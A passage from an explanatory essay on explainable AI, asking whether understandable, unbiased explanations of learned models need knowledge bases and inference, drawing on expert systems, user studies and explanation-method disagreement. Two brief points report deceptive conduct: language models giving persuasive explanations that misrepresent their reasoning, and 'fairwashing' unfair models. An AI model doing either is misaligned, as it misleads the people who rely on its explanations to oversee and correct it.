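# Whether unbiased, understandable explanations of learned systems need knowledge bases and inference

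## Learned systems, explanations and knowledge bases

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. Most of this work now concerns learned systems, such as image classifiers, credit-scoring models and chatbots, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from hand-written rules. These systems often work well, but the people who built them often cannot tell why they produced a particular output. Some researchers want to solve this problem with an older branch of AI that uses explicit statements and logical rules. They think a program should combine what the learned system detects with stored knowledge about the world and derive the explanation itself, so that no person has to fill in the missing steps.

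### What the parameters leave out

The best-known kind of learned system is the neural network. It receives its input, such as a photograph or a loan application, as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and there can be many millions of them. A training procedure sets them automatically. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a large set of examples and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. Developers design this procedure, but according to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

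Anyone who has a learned system's parameters can recompute every output exactly, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes neural networks as structurally transparent, although their inner workings elude understanding. The individual numbers in the calculation do not correspond to concepts a user would recognize. For example, no single weight in a credit model stands for "missed payments". In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the way a network spreads information across its weighted connections. Examining neurons, the network's individual units, is of limited help because many of them respond to several different kinds of feature.

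Even a small network can be hard to decipher. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of such internal mechanisms, has had successes of this kind, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as still confined to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

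### One output or the whole model

If a bank's system refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know why, and a regulator may want to know how the system treats applicants in general. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, distinguish explanations of an individual decision, with its particular circumstances, from explanations of the mechanism that makes all the decisions. Before the system has decided a case, usually only the mechanism can be explained, unless the model is so simple and so fully specified in advance that one can work out what it will do with a given applicant. Afterwards, both can be explained. Besold and Uckelman add that some true answers explain nothing. Telling the applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" gives her the same sort of reason as "because I said so".

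A second distinction is between models that people can read directly and models that need a post-hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards by a separate method. Decision trees and linear regressions serve as their own explanations if they are small. A decision tree is a series of questions (is the income above this threshold? has the applicant missed a payment?) that leads to a decision, and a linear regression gives each input a weight and adds up the results. A large neural network needs a post-hoc explanation, which may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a sentence in English, or a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs.

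Researchers disagree about which explanation methods count as post hoc. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) compares several definitions. Under one, every method that does not clarify the model's own workings is post hoc. Another limits the term to methods that make no use of the model's internal state, which would exclude a picture of what a network's layers respond to. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that even an explanation built with information from within the network is not guaranteed to result from the same operation that produced the decision. A post-hoc explanation can read very well and still have low fidelity, meaning that it does not closely match what the model does.

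### Knowledge bases and inference

Expert systems, the first commercially viable AI programs, raised this difficulty in a much milder form. People wrote down what specialists knew as symbols and rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". A user could follow the reasoning from the symptoms to the diagnosis, and *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) calls such systems inherently interpretable for that reason. But in 1983 William Clancey questioned whether loosely structured sets of rules like MYCIN's were suitable for teaching students.

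Expert systems had two parts that matter here. A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements about a domain, written so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Inference is the drawing of those conclusions by fixed rules, and a program that does it is a reasoner. An example in *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024) shows the whole process in miniature:

- Fact: Alice works at XYZ Corp.
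- Fact: XYZ Corp is in New York.
- Rule: a person who works at a company works in the city where the company is.
- Conclusion: Alice works in New York.

The reasoner derived the conclusion by matching the two facts against the rule, which requires no understanding of companies or cities. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to these three statements and see which one to dispute. Inference guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and it does not check them. If Alice works from home in Boston, for example, the derivation is still valid but the rule is wrong.

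An ontology is a knowledge base that defines the concepts of a domain, called classes, and how they relate. For example, if an ontology states that every mother is a parent, a reasoner can infer from the fact that Mary is a mother that she is also a parent, as *Link Analysis meets Ontologies* (2021) illustrates. The ontologies listed in that paper include one with 12 classes and the Gene Ontology, which covers gene products and their functions, with 62,201.

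The definitions in an ontology are partly a matter of choice. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives the example of an "event", which one ontology may define as having exactly one venue and one start time, while another may allow several of each. The Olympics are an event only under the second definition. Neither definition is the correct one, because both are conventions, and the usefulness of each depends on how many people agree to it and apply it consistently.

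### Opaque, interpretable, comprehensible, truly explainable

The best-known proposal to bring a reasoner back in to explain learned systems is a short position paper by Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017). *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* observed that researchers used the word "explainable" without an agreed meaning. Doran and colleagues searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science for words built on "explain", "interpret" and "compreh-". Sometimes the terms referred to probing a system's mechanism, and sometimes to how a particular input led to its output. They drew up a typology from these findings.

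An *opaque* system shows the user nothing about how it turns input into output. This can be for commercial reasons, for example because a company licenses out a program but keeps its workings secret, or because the method is one where inspecting the program would give no insight into how it reaches its results.

In an *interpretable* system, the user can see, study and understand how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. A regression model is interpretable because the user can compare its weights to see how much each input counts. Deep neural networks, which learn their own features from the raw input, are unlikely to be interpretable for most users.

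A *comprehensible* system emits symbols along with its output, usually words but sometimes pictures, and the user works out from them how the input relates to the output. Doran and colleagues give the example of an image for which the system emits symbols that stand for the objects in it. A user will notice that these objects are often found together in a factory, and the output then makes sense to her. But she makes that connection herself, from what she already knows about factories, and another user might make a different connection or insist on a tighter one. Doran and colleagues therefore treat comprehensibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how easily the user can put the symbols together.

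The type a system resembles can also depend on who is asking, and they use the example of a doctor. To most patients, a doctor is a kind of black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. She is like a comprehensible system when she explains the diagnosis to them through the main findings, without going into how the tests work. She is like an interpretable system to her colleagues, because she can lay out the technical route from symptoms and results to the same diagnosis, and they can check whether each piece of evidence received a reasonable weight.

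The labels opaque, interpretable and comprehensible can overlap. A system is interpretable if people can inspect its mechanism, and comprehensible in this sense if it outputs useful symbols alongside its answer. An opaque system can therefore be comprehensible, and Besold and Uckelman call such a system a "communicating black box". A decision tree that also printed a few words about each case would be both interpretable and comprehensible.

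Interpretable and comprehensible systems both require a person to compose the explanation. Doran and colleagues call a system *truly explainable* only if it also composes the explanation itself. A reasoner would take the emitted symbols, look up in a knowledge base how the things they stand for are related, and deduce a statement that links them to the system's decision. In the factory example, the knowledge base would supply the knowledge of what belongs in a factory, so the user would not have to. To build such a system, Doran and colleagues looked to neural-symbolic integration, the research programme that joins neural networks with logic. Its practitioners translate existing knowledge into a network, let the network learn more from examples, and then extract symbolic knowledge from it. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues write in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) that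 this extraction "provides explanation".

Doran and colleagues proposed the truly explainable type in the closing section of their paper, with a diagram but no experiment. In the same month, Sarker and colleagues, a group that included Doran, published small first tests of a related design. They tested only the reasoning half, using photographs that already had labels and assuming that a trained network had assigned them. The most recent work in this line, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), uses a knowledge base to describe what the units of image classifiers respond to.

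### The claim

The claim is that an explanation of a learned system can be both understandable and unbiased only if a program infers it from what the system detects together with a knowledge base. This wording is close to that of Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), who write in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* that justifying a network's result *requires* reasoning over knowledge bases, and who cite Doran and colleagues (2017) for this. Doran and colleagues worry that analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently, though their paper does not use the word "unbiased".

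The claim that unbiased, understandable explanations of learned systems require knowledge bases and inference is strong, and many who work with background knowledge make a weaker one. *ReasonX* (2026), for example, holds that background knowledge, meaning relevant information that does not emerge from the data, can significantly improve an explanation. That could be true even if good explanations are possible without such knowledge.

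Whether the strong version of the claim holds depends first on what "understandable" means. A doctor's patient and colleague need different explanations, and a derivation that is valid at every step may still help neither. There has to be some way to tell whether a given user has understood.

"Unbiased" is no clearer. It could mean free of the analyst's personal assumptions, as Doran and colleagues meant it. But a knowledge base also reflects its writers' decisions, such as what counts as an event. The learned system may also have picked up prejudices from its data, and an explanation that left those out would be biased in another way.

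The explanation may still not be true of the model. Bennetot and colleagues, who favour combining networks with knowledge bases, find that nothing in the 2017 design connects the externally supplied knowledge base with the network's operations. The explanation therefore describes what the network should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn. For example, a reasoner could correctly infer from the objects in a photograph that it shows a factory, when the network had relied on the colour of the light.

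## What makes an explanation understandable

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is the simplest way to find out if it is understandable, but their answers are unreliable. Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people often do not notice that they have failed to understand an explanation. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite an experiment that measured people's understanding of everyday objects by having them explain the objects with diagrams. The participants had consistently overestimated their understanding.

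On this approach, comprehensibility is how well a given user can understand and use an explanation, as shown by the user's performance afterwards. This is a better test than whether the user calls the explanation clear, since a loan applicant may say that of the bank's explanation and still have no idea what to change in her next application. It is also a stricter standard than that of Doran and colleagues, who require only that a comprehensible system emit symbols along with its output, because a user can recognize every symbol and still be unable to do anything with them.

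### Six things a user might be able to do

Speith and colleagues sort the relevant abilities into six groups. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | In the hiring example | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | The hiring manager sees that "10" is April's place in the ranking | Most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing | April can judge whether the system treated her unfairly | Participants choose between equally accurate models that work in different ways |
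| Predicting | A job consultant can foresee that the system will rank April highly | Participants work out a decision tree's output for a given input |
| Intervening | April can add information that will raise her rank | Participants find which values they would have to change to alter a tree's decision |
| Explaining | Someone can name the inputs that led to April's rank | Participants find out why a model fails |
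| Designing | A developer can specify a fair system from scratch | Speith and colleagues know of no experiment |

The later abilities in the table tend to be harder to acquire, but a person can have one without those above it. For example, someone who knows nothing about the job may be able to explain how the system ranked April but not judge whether the ranking was appropriate. Speith and colleagues also warn against always aiming for the hardest abilities. April needs to assess one decision, while an auditor checking the system for fairness has to predict whether its future decisions will be fair. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the other, so calling an explanation understandable makes little sense without naming the user and the task.

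### Michie's criteria and a test for them

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988 that machine learning should be judged partly by its effect on people. He set out three criteria of increasing difficulty:

- *Weak*: the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- *Strong*: the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols, for example as rules.
- *Ultra-strong*: the system also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would after studying the training data alone.

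Most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion. No one had documented an attempt to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion until *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure it. The paper used inductive logic programming, in which the learner receives background knowledge and positive and negative examples of a concept. The learner then looks for rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. These learners have a knowledge base and use inference from the start, so they should be a favourable case for the claim that understandable explanations need both.

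Muggleton and colleagues took their measure from the comprehension tests that schools give to children. A child reads a short text and answers questions about it, some of which require her to infer something that the text does not state. Their participants read a logic program instead. One of their sample programs, put into English, runs as follows:

- X is a *p* of Y if X is a *p1* of someone who is a *p1* of Y.
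- X is a *p1* of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is a *p1* of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- John is the father of Mary.
- Mary is the mother of Harry.

The question is whether John is a *p* of Harry. John is Mary's father, so he is a *p1* of Mary. Mary is Harry's mother, so she is a *p1* of Harry, and John is therefore a *p* of Harry. A reader who notices that *p1* means "parent" and *p* means "grandparent" can answer at once, while anyone else has to work through the rules.

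Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility for a population as the average accuracy with which people from that population can classify new cases after studying the program briefly. The same program can therefore score high among logicians and low among nurses. They also distinguish public symbols, which everyone in the population already knows, from private ones such as *p1*. The distinction matters because the systems that learn these programs can invent auxiliary concepts that nobody has named. In the first of their two sets of experiments, comprehensibility depended on both the presence of these private symbols and the complexity of the program.

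The second set tested the ultra-strong criterion with a learner called Metagol. Participants could not learn a relational concept (one that depends on how things are related, such as "grandparent") from examples, but they applied it correctly when given the definition that Metagol had learned. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained.

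This is good evidence that rules learned by a machine can teach people something. It is weaker evidence about explanations of neural networks, because the participants' task was to apply the concept. Metagol's rules were the learned model itself, so anyone who could apply them also knew what the model would do. A separate explanation of a neural network can differ from what the network does, so a person might learn from it to classify new cases correctly and have no idea where the network will go wrong. Testing whether they understand the network would require scoring their predictions of its outputs, including its mistakes.

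Symbolic explanations also vary a good deal in how understandable they are. Muggleton and colleagues review several earlier user studies. In one, participants ranked decision trees as more understandable than rules. In another, which measured accuracy, speed and confidence on a set of problems, decision tables did best. A third compared decision lists with decision sets. Each rule in a decision list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, which the reader has to keep in mind, whereas the rules in a decision set can be read separately. People who saw decision sets were three times as accurate in describing what the model included in a class, and they needed fewer words and less time.

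### When an explanation does harm

An explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation would. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying cells, each of which belongs to an island and carries symbols for resources. The first to hold three cells on one island or three pieces of the same resource wins. Participants saw a position and chose between two moves. Some learned by themselves, and others received explanations in words and pictures along with a training example.

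The explanations came from a logic program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses. One of its rules uses the notion of a pair, which is a line with two of a player's marks and an empty third square. Under this rule, a player who can't win immediately makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins on the next turn.

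An earlier program of the same family had learned a rule without the notion of a pair. The rule is to pick a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and every reply still leaves the player a winning move. This rule is also correct, but a person using it has to check the opponent's replies one by one, which counting pairs makes unnecessary. Ai and colleagues had put the notion of a pair into the later program's background knowledge, so the program did not discover this shortcut itself.

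Ai and colleagues measure the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who received it minus the accuracy of people who learned unaided. A negative result means that the explanation did harm. To predict whether an explanation will help or harm, they propose a "cognitive window" that limits how complex the rules are to state and how much a person has to hold in mind while carrying them out. In their trials, people did significantly better than those who taught themselves when the explanation fell within the window, and significantly worse when it fell outside. They conclude that only a short theory that is simple to carry out can help.

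The result supports the weaker claim that background knowledge can improve an explanation, since a well-chosen concept spared people a search. But although a machine produced the rules, people did part of the work of making them understandable. The researchers chose the concept, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title as the 2018 one, describes the words and pictures in the Island Game as hand-crafted.

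### Why is that car red?

A person may understand every word of an answer and still not have received an explanation. Besold and Uckelman illustrate this with the question "Why is that car red?" and offer several answers:

- It reflects light with a wavelength of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres.
- Someone painted it red.
- No one painted it blue.
- Red is the owner's favourite colour.
- The dealer had only red cars when the owner bought it.

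All of these explanations could be true of the same car. The first suits a physics lesson. The second suits police officers who have been looking for a blue car and find a red one with the right number plate. The last would satisfy a friend who knows that the owner usually prefers other colours, but it would be no use to the physics class.

Besold and Uckelman set three conditions that a reason must meet to count as an explanation in practice. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, it must let the hearer act in a more informed way, and it must approximate the truth, although it need not be strictly true. The wavelength answer fails the second condition for someone who has no concept of wavelengths, because she cannot act on it. Besold and Uckelman defend requiring only approximate truth with the history of physics, in which successive models of the atom each explained more than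 the last, although later models replaced them. They contrast these models with the belief that thunder is Thor banging his hammer. In the right setting that story is relevant and even suggests an action, such as making a sacrifice, but it is so far from the truth that it explains badly. They deliberately leave open how close to the truth an explanation must be.

They conclude from this dependence on context that no single answer from a decision system is sure to explain the decision to everyone. This is a problem for the truly explainable system that Doran and colleagues proposed. If the knowledge base covers only the domain, the reasoner will give a physicist and a police officer the same answer. To tailor the answer to each person, it would also need information about what they know and why they are asking.

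Besold and Uckelman go further and claim that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what a person knows is private. That seems too strong. A teacher cannot see into a pupil's mind either, but she can test the pupil's understanding, and the experiments on logic programs also used tests. Besold and Uckelman also require the user to feel that her search for an explanation is over. Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, she may well feel this before she understands, so the feeling cannot replace a test.

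### Contrasts, selection and causes

Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation is the usual source for what people expect when they ask why. According to Miller, good explanations are contrastive, selective and causal. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, they expect a few of the reasons instead of all of them, and they look for causes.

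A derivation from a knowledge base does not automatically have any of these features. It shows that a conclusion follows from premises, but a rejected applicant may want to know why she was not accepted. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes asking why a system reached an outcome from asking why it did not reach a different one, and surveys methods for answering each question. In one of its examples, a program that manages a telephone network plans to move resources in a data centre, and an engineer asks why it does not start with a router.

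But contrast does not always help. Muggleton and colleagues report a study in which people watched a system work, with various explanations, and then took a test on how it worked. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it did not behave in some other way led to lower understanding, although people still performed adequately.

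Selection matters because a complete explanation can contain too much to use. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with social workers in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The model that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20 was a linear regression, which Doran and colleagues would call interpretable, but it had 461 inputs. Zytek and colleagues built a display showing how much each input had raised or lowered the score.

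In a trial, 13 of these specialists rated the display helpful in 91.8 per cent of their case analyses. But they complained that it listed too many factors, so the revised version showed only ten unless the user asked for more. Some factors also overlapped. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age bands, and the display could give one a large effect and the other none. Statisticians call a factor that raises the score a "positive contribution", but a higher risk is bad news to a social worker, so Zytek and colleagues wrote "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead.

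The social workers also wanted to know what changes to a child's situation could reduce the risk. The model could not be used to find this out because it had learned which factors are associated with children being taken from their homes, not what causes these removals. When Zytek and colleagues let users alter a factor and see how the score changed, the social workers worried that others would mistake the result for advice.

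This display used no knowledge base and no inference, yet trained social workers found it helpful. This is some evidence against the claim that understandable explanations need both. The evidence is limited because it consists of the users' own ratings. The social workers also brought years of knowledge about families to the list of factors, so Doran and colleagues would say that the social workers composed the explanation themselves.

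People's own standards for explanations are an unreliable guide to what a machine should produce. According to Schmid and Wrede, people judge an explanation by whether it is relevant, coherent and non-circular, not whether it is logically correct and complete. But people find circularity hard to detect, and their preference for simple explanations can also mislead them.

### What the expert systems left out

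Explanation was already a problem with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose builders had trouble explaining the results even though the systems had a knowledge base and a reasoner. Historians of AI sometimes write as if the problem began with neural networks. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024), for example, holds that it "did not really arise" in the days of symbolic AI, because the programs operated on symbols that meant something to people, such as "red" or "dog".

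*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of explanation offered by MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. If a doctor asked *why*, the program gave the facts and the part of the task that lay behind its question or conclusion. If the doctor asked *how*, it listed the steps that had produced the conclusion. Such a list, called a trace, is faithful to the program's reasoning because it records the rules the program actually used.

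William Clancey's best-known example of what was missing is a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline:

- If the patient is under eight years old, do not prescribe tetracycline.

The trace for a six-year-old is short. Six is less than eight, so the rule applies and the program rules out tetracycline. A medical student can follow each step and still not know why the child's age matters. It matters because tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A student who knows this can remember the rule more easily and see when to break it, for example if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

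Clancey argued in 1983 that MYCIN's rules left out the knowledge that justified them. The specialists had relied on that knowledge when they wrote the rules, but the program could reach the right conclusion without it. Its absence became a problem when people tried to teach from the rules or had to modify rules that someone else had written.

NEOMYCIN, a successor built for teaching, therefore stored its problem-solving strategies separately from the causes of disease. The strategies were rules for general tasks, such as forming and pursuing a hypothesis, and the explanations could mention them. Traces had only listed the rules used, without showing what the program was trying to achieve with them. But Chari and colleagues suspect that the new explanations contained more detail than users would want.

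William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, automatically wrote the advice program from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles for treatment. It recorded which facts and principles had led to each part of the code, so when a doctor asked about a step, it could give the medical reason for it. Swartout tried the method on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug.

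Swartout later developed the Explainable Expert System with Johanna Moore. The system drew its explanations from separate stores of knowledge about the domain, problem solving and terminology, and used the dialogue with the user to decide how to proceed. Others, including Wick and Thompson, built explanations using a line of reasoning separate from the program's own.

The same difficulty arose again with ontologies. A reasoner can justify each statement it derives by listing the statements it used, but Chari and colleagues note that these lists can overwhelm people. One group of researchers responded with "laconic" justifications, which keep only the parts of each statement that the conclusion needs. Čyras and colleagues, who work on machine reasoning themselves, accept that being symbolic is hardly enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable.

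An accurate trace of inference may explain nothing to its reader. Understandable explanations may still require a knowledge base and inference, even though these are not always enough. NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN lend this claim some support, since both addressed the problem by adding knowledge. That knowledge had to cover why the rules hold, what the program is trying to do and, in the later systems, what the user has asked. An ontology that states only that wardrobes are furniture contains none of this.

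### Recent attempts to teach people what machines have learned

Researchers have continued to test the ultra-strong criterion with logic programs. The 2025 paper *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* describes a later experiment that used explanations built from templates and presented in sequence to help people rediscover merge sort, a standard method of sorting a list. Writing such templates takes human effort, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an obvious way to reduce that effort.

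The 2025 paper compared people who learned by themselves with people who received explanations of learned logic programs, written by either language models or experts. The aim was to teach a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which example to ask about next. As in the earlier experiments, the paper measured how well people could predict, not how much they liked what they had read. The language models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. The paper suggests that explanations written by language models may not suit human readers, possibly because the models lack explicit representations of what a person knows and thinks.

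*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes the same criterion, ultra-strong learning, as a central objective for systems that carry out scientific research. A discovery would then have to improve what human scientists can do. The paper adds that different scientists may need different explanations of the same result, and it warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached their conclusions.

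## What it means for an explanation to be unbiased

Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, and it associated a history of asthma with lower risk. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma is a lung disease. The likely reason, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), is that asthma patients typically receive prompt, aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model was very accurate on its test data, but it would probably have badly underestimated the risk to an asthma patient who had not received this treatment.

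Someone who calls an explanation of this model biased could mean at least four different things:

- *Analyst-dependence*: the explanation varies with the background knowledge of the person who builds it. One analyst attributes the asthma effect to good treatment, and another to an error in the data.
- *Persuasion*: someone has shaped the explanation to suit its audience. For example, a developer leaves out asthma because doctors would find it absurd.
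- *Concealed model bias*: the explanation omits a bias that the model has learned, so doctors never find out that the model counts asthma in a patient's favour.
- *Slanted knowledge*: the facts behind the explanation are themselves one-sided, for example because a medical knowledge base covers a disease only as it affects men.

Removing one kind of bias from an explanation can leave another in place or make it worse. Suppose a hospital wants all its doctors to receive the same explanation, so it replaces the analyst with a reasoner and a medical knowledge base. According to the knowledge base, youth lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia and asthma raises it. When the model rates a young asthmatic as low-risk, the reasoner searches for facts about her that would justify the rating and finds her age. Every doctor then reads that she is at low risk because she is young, even if the model based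 its rating on something else.

The explanation no longer depends on the analyst, and every statement in the knowledge base is correct. But it omits the asthma, which also counted in her favour in the model, so the doctors have no reason to suspect a problem. They would have been better off without the reasoner, because Caruana and colleagues had used a type of model that graphs each factor's contribution, and a doctor could have seen the fault in the graph.

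An unbiased explanation of a biased model must therefore report the bias. In this case, it would have to include the fact that the model lowered its estimate of the patient's risk because of her asthma. That reasoning is medically wrong, but describing it accurately helps people correct the model. Weld and Bansal suggest that a specialist could set asthma's contribution to zero, or that the developers could add a factor for whether the patient had recently seen a lung doctor.

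### How much explanations depend on the analyst

Doran and colleagues said they wanted a reasoner because explanations can depend on the analyst. They did not test how large this problem is, but other researchers have since studied how people read explanations.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, and the model's predictions spiked at 38. The participants had charts showing how much each input contributed to the predictions. Six worked with a model that people can read directly, and five with SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction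 among the inputs.

Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. One was unsure why 38 mattered so much but accepted it because the chart clearly showed it. On average, the participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the factor names swapped, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as ready to deploy the model. Few people in either group fully understood the charts. Depending on the type of chart, between 1.9 and 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant.

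Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same charts. Of those who saw the correct SHAP charts, one thought the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more, since they are more likely to inherit. Another was troubled that marital status was the top predictor and asked whether lenders should then approve loans to married people but not single ones. Participants with more machine learning experience tended to read the charts more accurately and trust the model less. Doran and colleagues feared this pattern, although the link between experience and distrust was fairly weak.

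More expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), including Kaur, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use the same SHAP charts to study a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices came up with stories to explain the charts, such as that passengers with expensive tickets survived because their part of the ship was more secure and had more lifeboats. The experts mainly used the charts to check ideas they already had, and several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model.

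The novices answered 80.9 per cent of the final questions correctly and the experts 74.2 per cent. With so few participants, this gap could easily be due to chance. The differences in method are more informative because they show that the two groups relied on different assumptions when they read the same explanation.

People without training fill in gaps too. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine of them about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed the participants three charts about one applicant and asked four questions about each chart. No single chart could answer all four questions, but the participants rarely noticed.

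One chart showed the smallest changes that would raise Alex's score to a given level. Seven of the nine participants thought the factors on it were the ones that had mattered most to his current score. That does not follow, because a long history of late payments could have lowered his score the most even if closing one loan were the quickest way to raise it. Another chart showed how much each factor had contributed to his score. Four of the nine wrongly thought it also showed what would happen if Alex increased a factor.

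Xuan and colleagues then showed participants all three charts together, which between them contained all the answers. Some participants still ignored a chart that conflicted with their view or took an apparent match as confirmation. In an online test with 316 people, a chatbot made participants significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions. It told them when a chart could not support their conclusion and then showed them one that could. The chatbot reduced the influence of people's own assumptions by explaining the limits of each chart rather than by supplying facts about the domain.

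Making explanations easier to read may even make the problem worse. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that users were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations. Users were also overconfident when they inferred things that an explanation did not contain.

### When the methods disagree

An analyst also has to choose an explanation method, and different methods can explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

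Krishna and colleagues measured this disagreement in several ways. The simplest compares two methods' lists of the most important factors and calculates the share they have in common. If each list has five factors and three appear on both, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts a shared factor only if it has the same position on both lists, and the strictest also requires it to push the prediction in the same direction.

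One study compared six explanation methods on four data sets. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measures of agreement about the 11 most important words. For photographs, SHAP agreed closely with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case. Their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated orders. But two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

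Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they do not all measure the same thing. LIME reports the weights of its simple model, whereas SHAP's numbers add up to the explained model's predicted probability. But when an analyst reports only one method, readers cannot see the choice the analyst made.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between explanations by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of a model that predicted a defendant's risk score for reoffending. About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one explanation were about the theory behind the method or how new it was, and almost as many were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them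 and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity.

Choosing an explanation by intuition can conceal a bias in the model. One participant observed that one method gave weight only to sensitive factors such as age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. An analyst who prefers a more natural-looking explanation would discard this warning. People can also conceal bias deliberately. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that post-hoc methods are open to "fairwashing", which means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair.

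*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that, when training a model, developers control how much explanation methods disagree about it. This could make an explanation depend less on the analyst's choice of method, but it would do so by changing the model. Two methods that agree can also both be wrong about the model.

All of this is good evidence that explanations depend on the people who choose and read them. But none of these experiments included an explanation derived from a knowledge base, so they don't yet show that a reasoner would do better.

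### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Bernease Herman, a data scientist at the University of Washington, was concerned with explanations that suit their users too well. In her short position paper *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), she distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations.

A *descriptive* strategy produces the most faithful explanation that its form allows. If the form is a decision tree, for example, the developer adjusts the tree until its outputs match the model's as closely as possible. A *persuasive* strategy gives up some fidelity to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or abilities, most often by making the explanation shorter. Herman does not mean that persuasive explanations are dishonest, but she asks when it becomes unethical to alter an explanation to make it more convincing.

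The line between descriptive and persuasive explanations is not entirely clear. Herman allows the form of an explanation to include a limit on complexity, such as a maximum number of questions in a decision tree. The most faithful tree within that limit is then descriptive. Later she treats the limit as a concession to the user, which would make the same tree persuasive.

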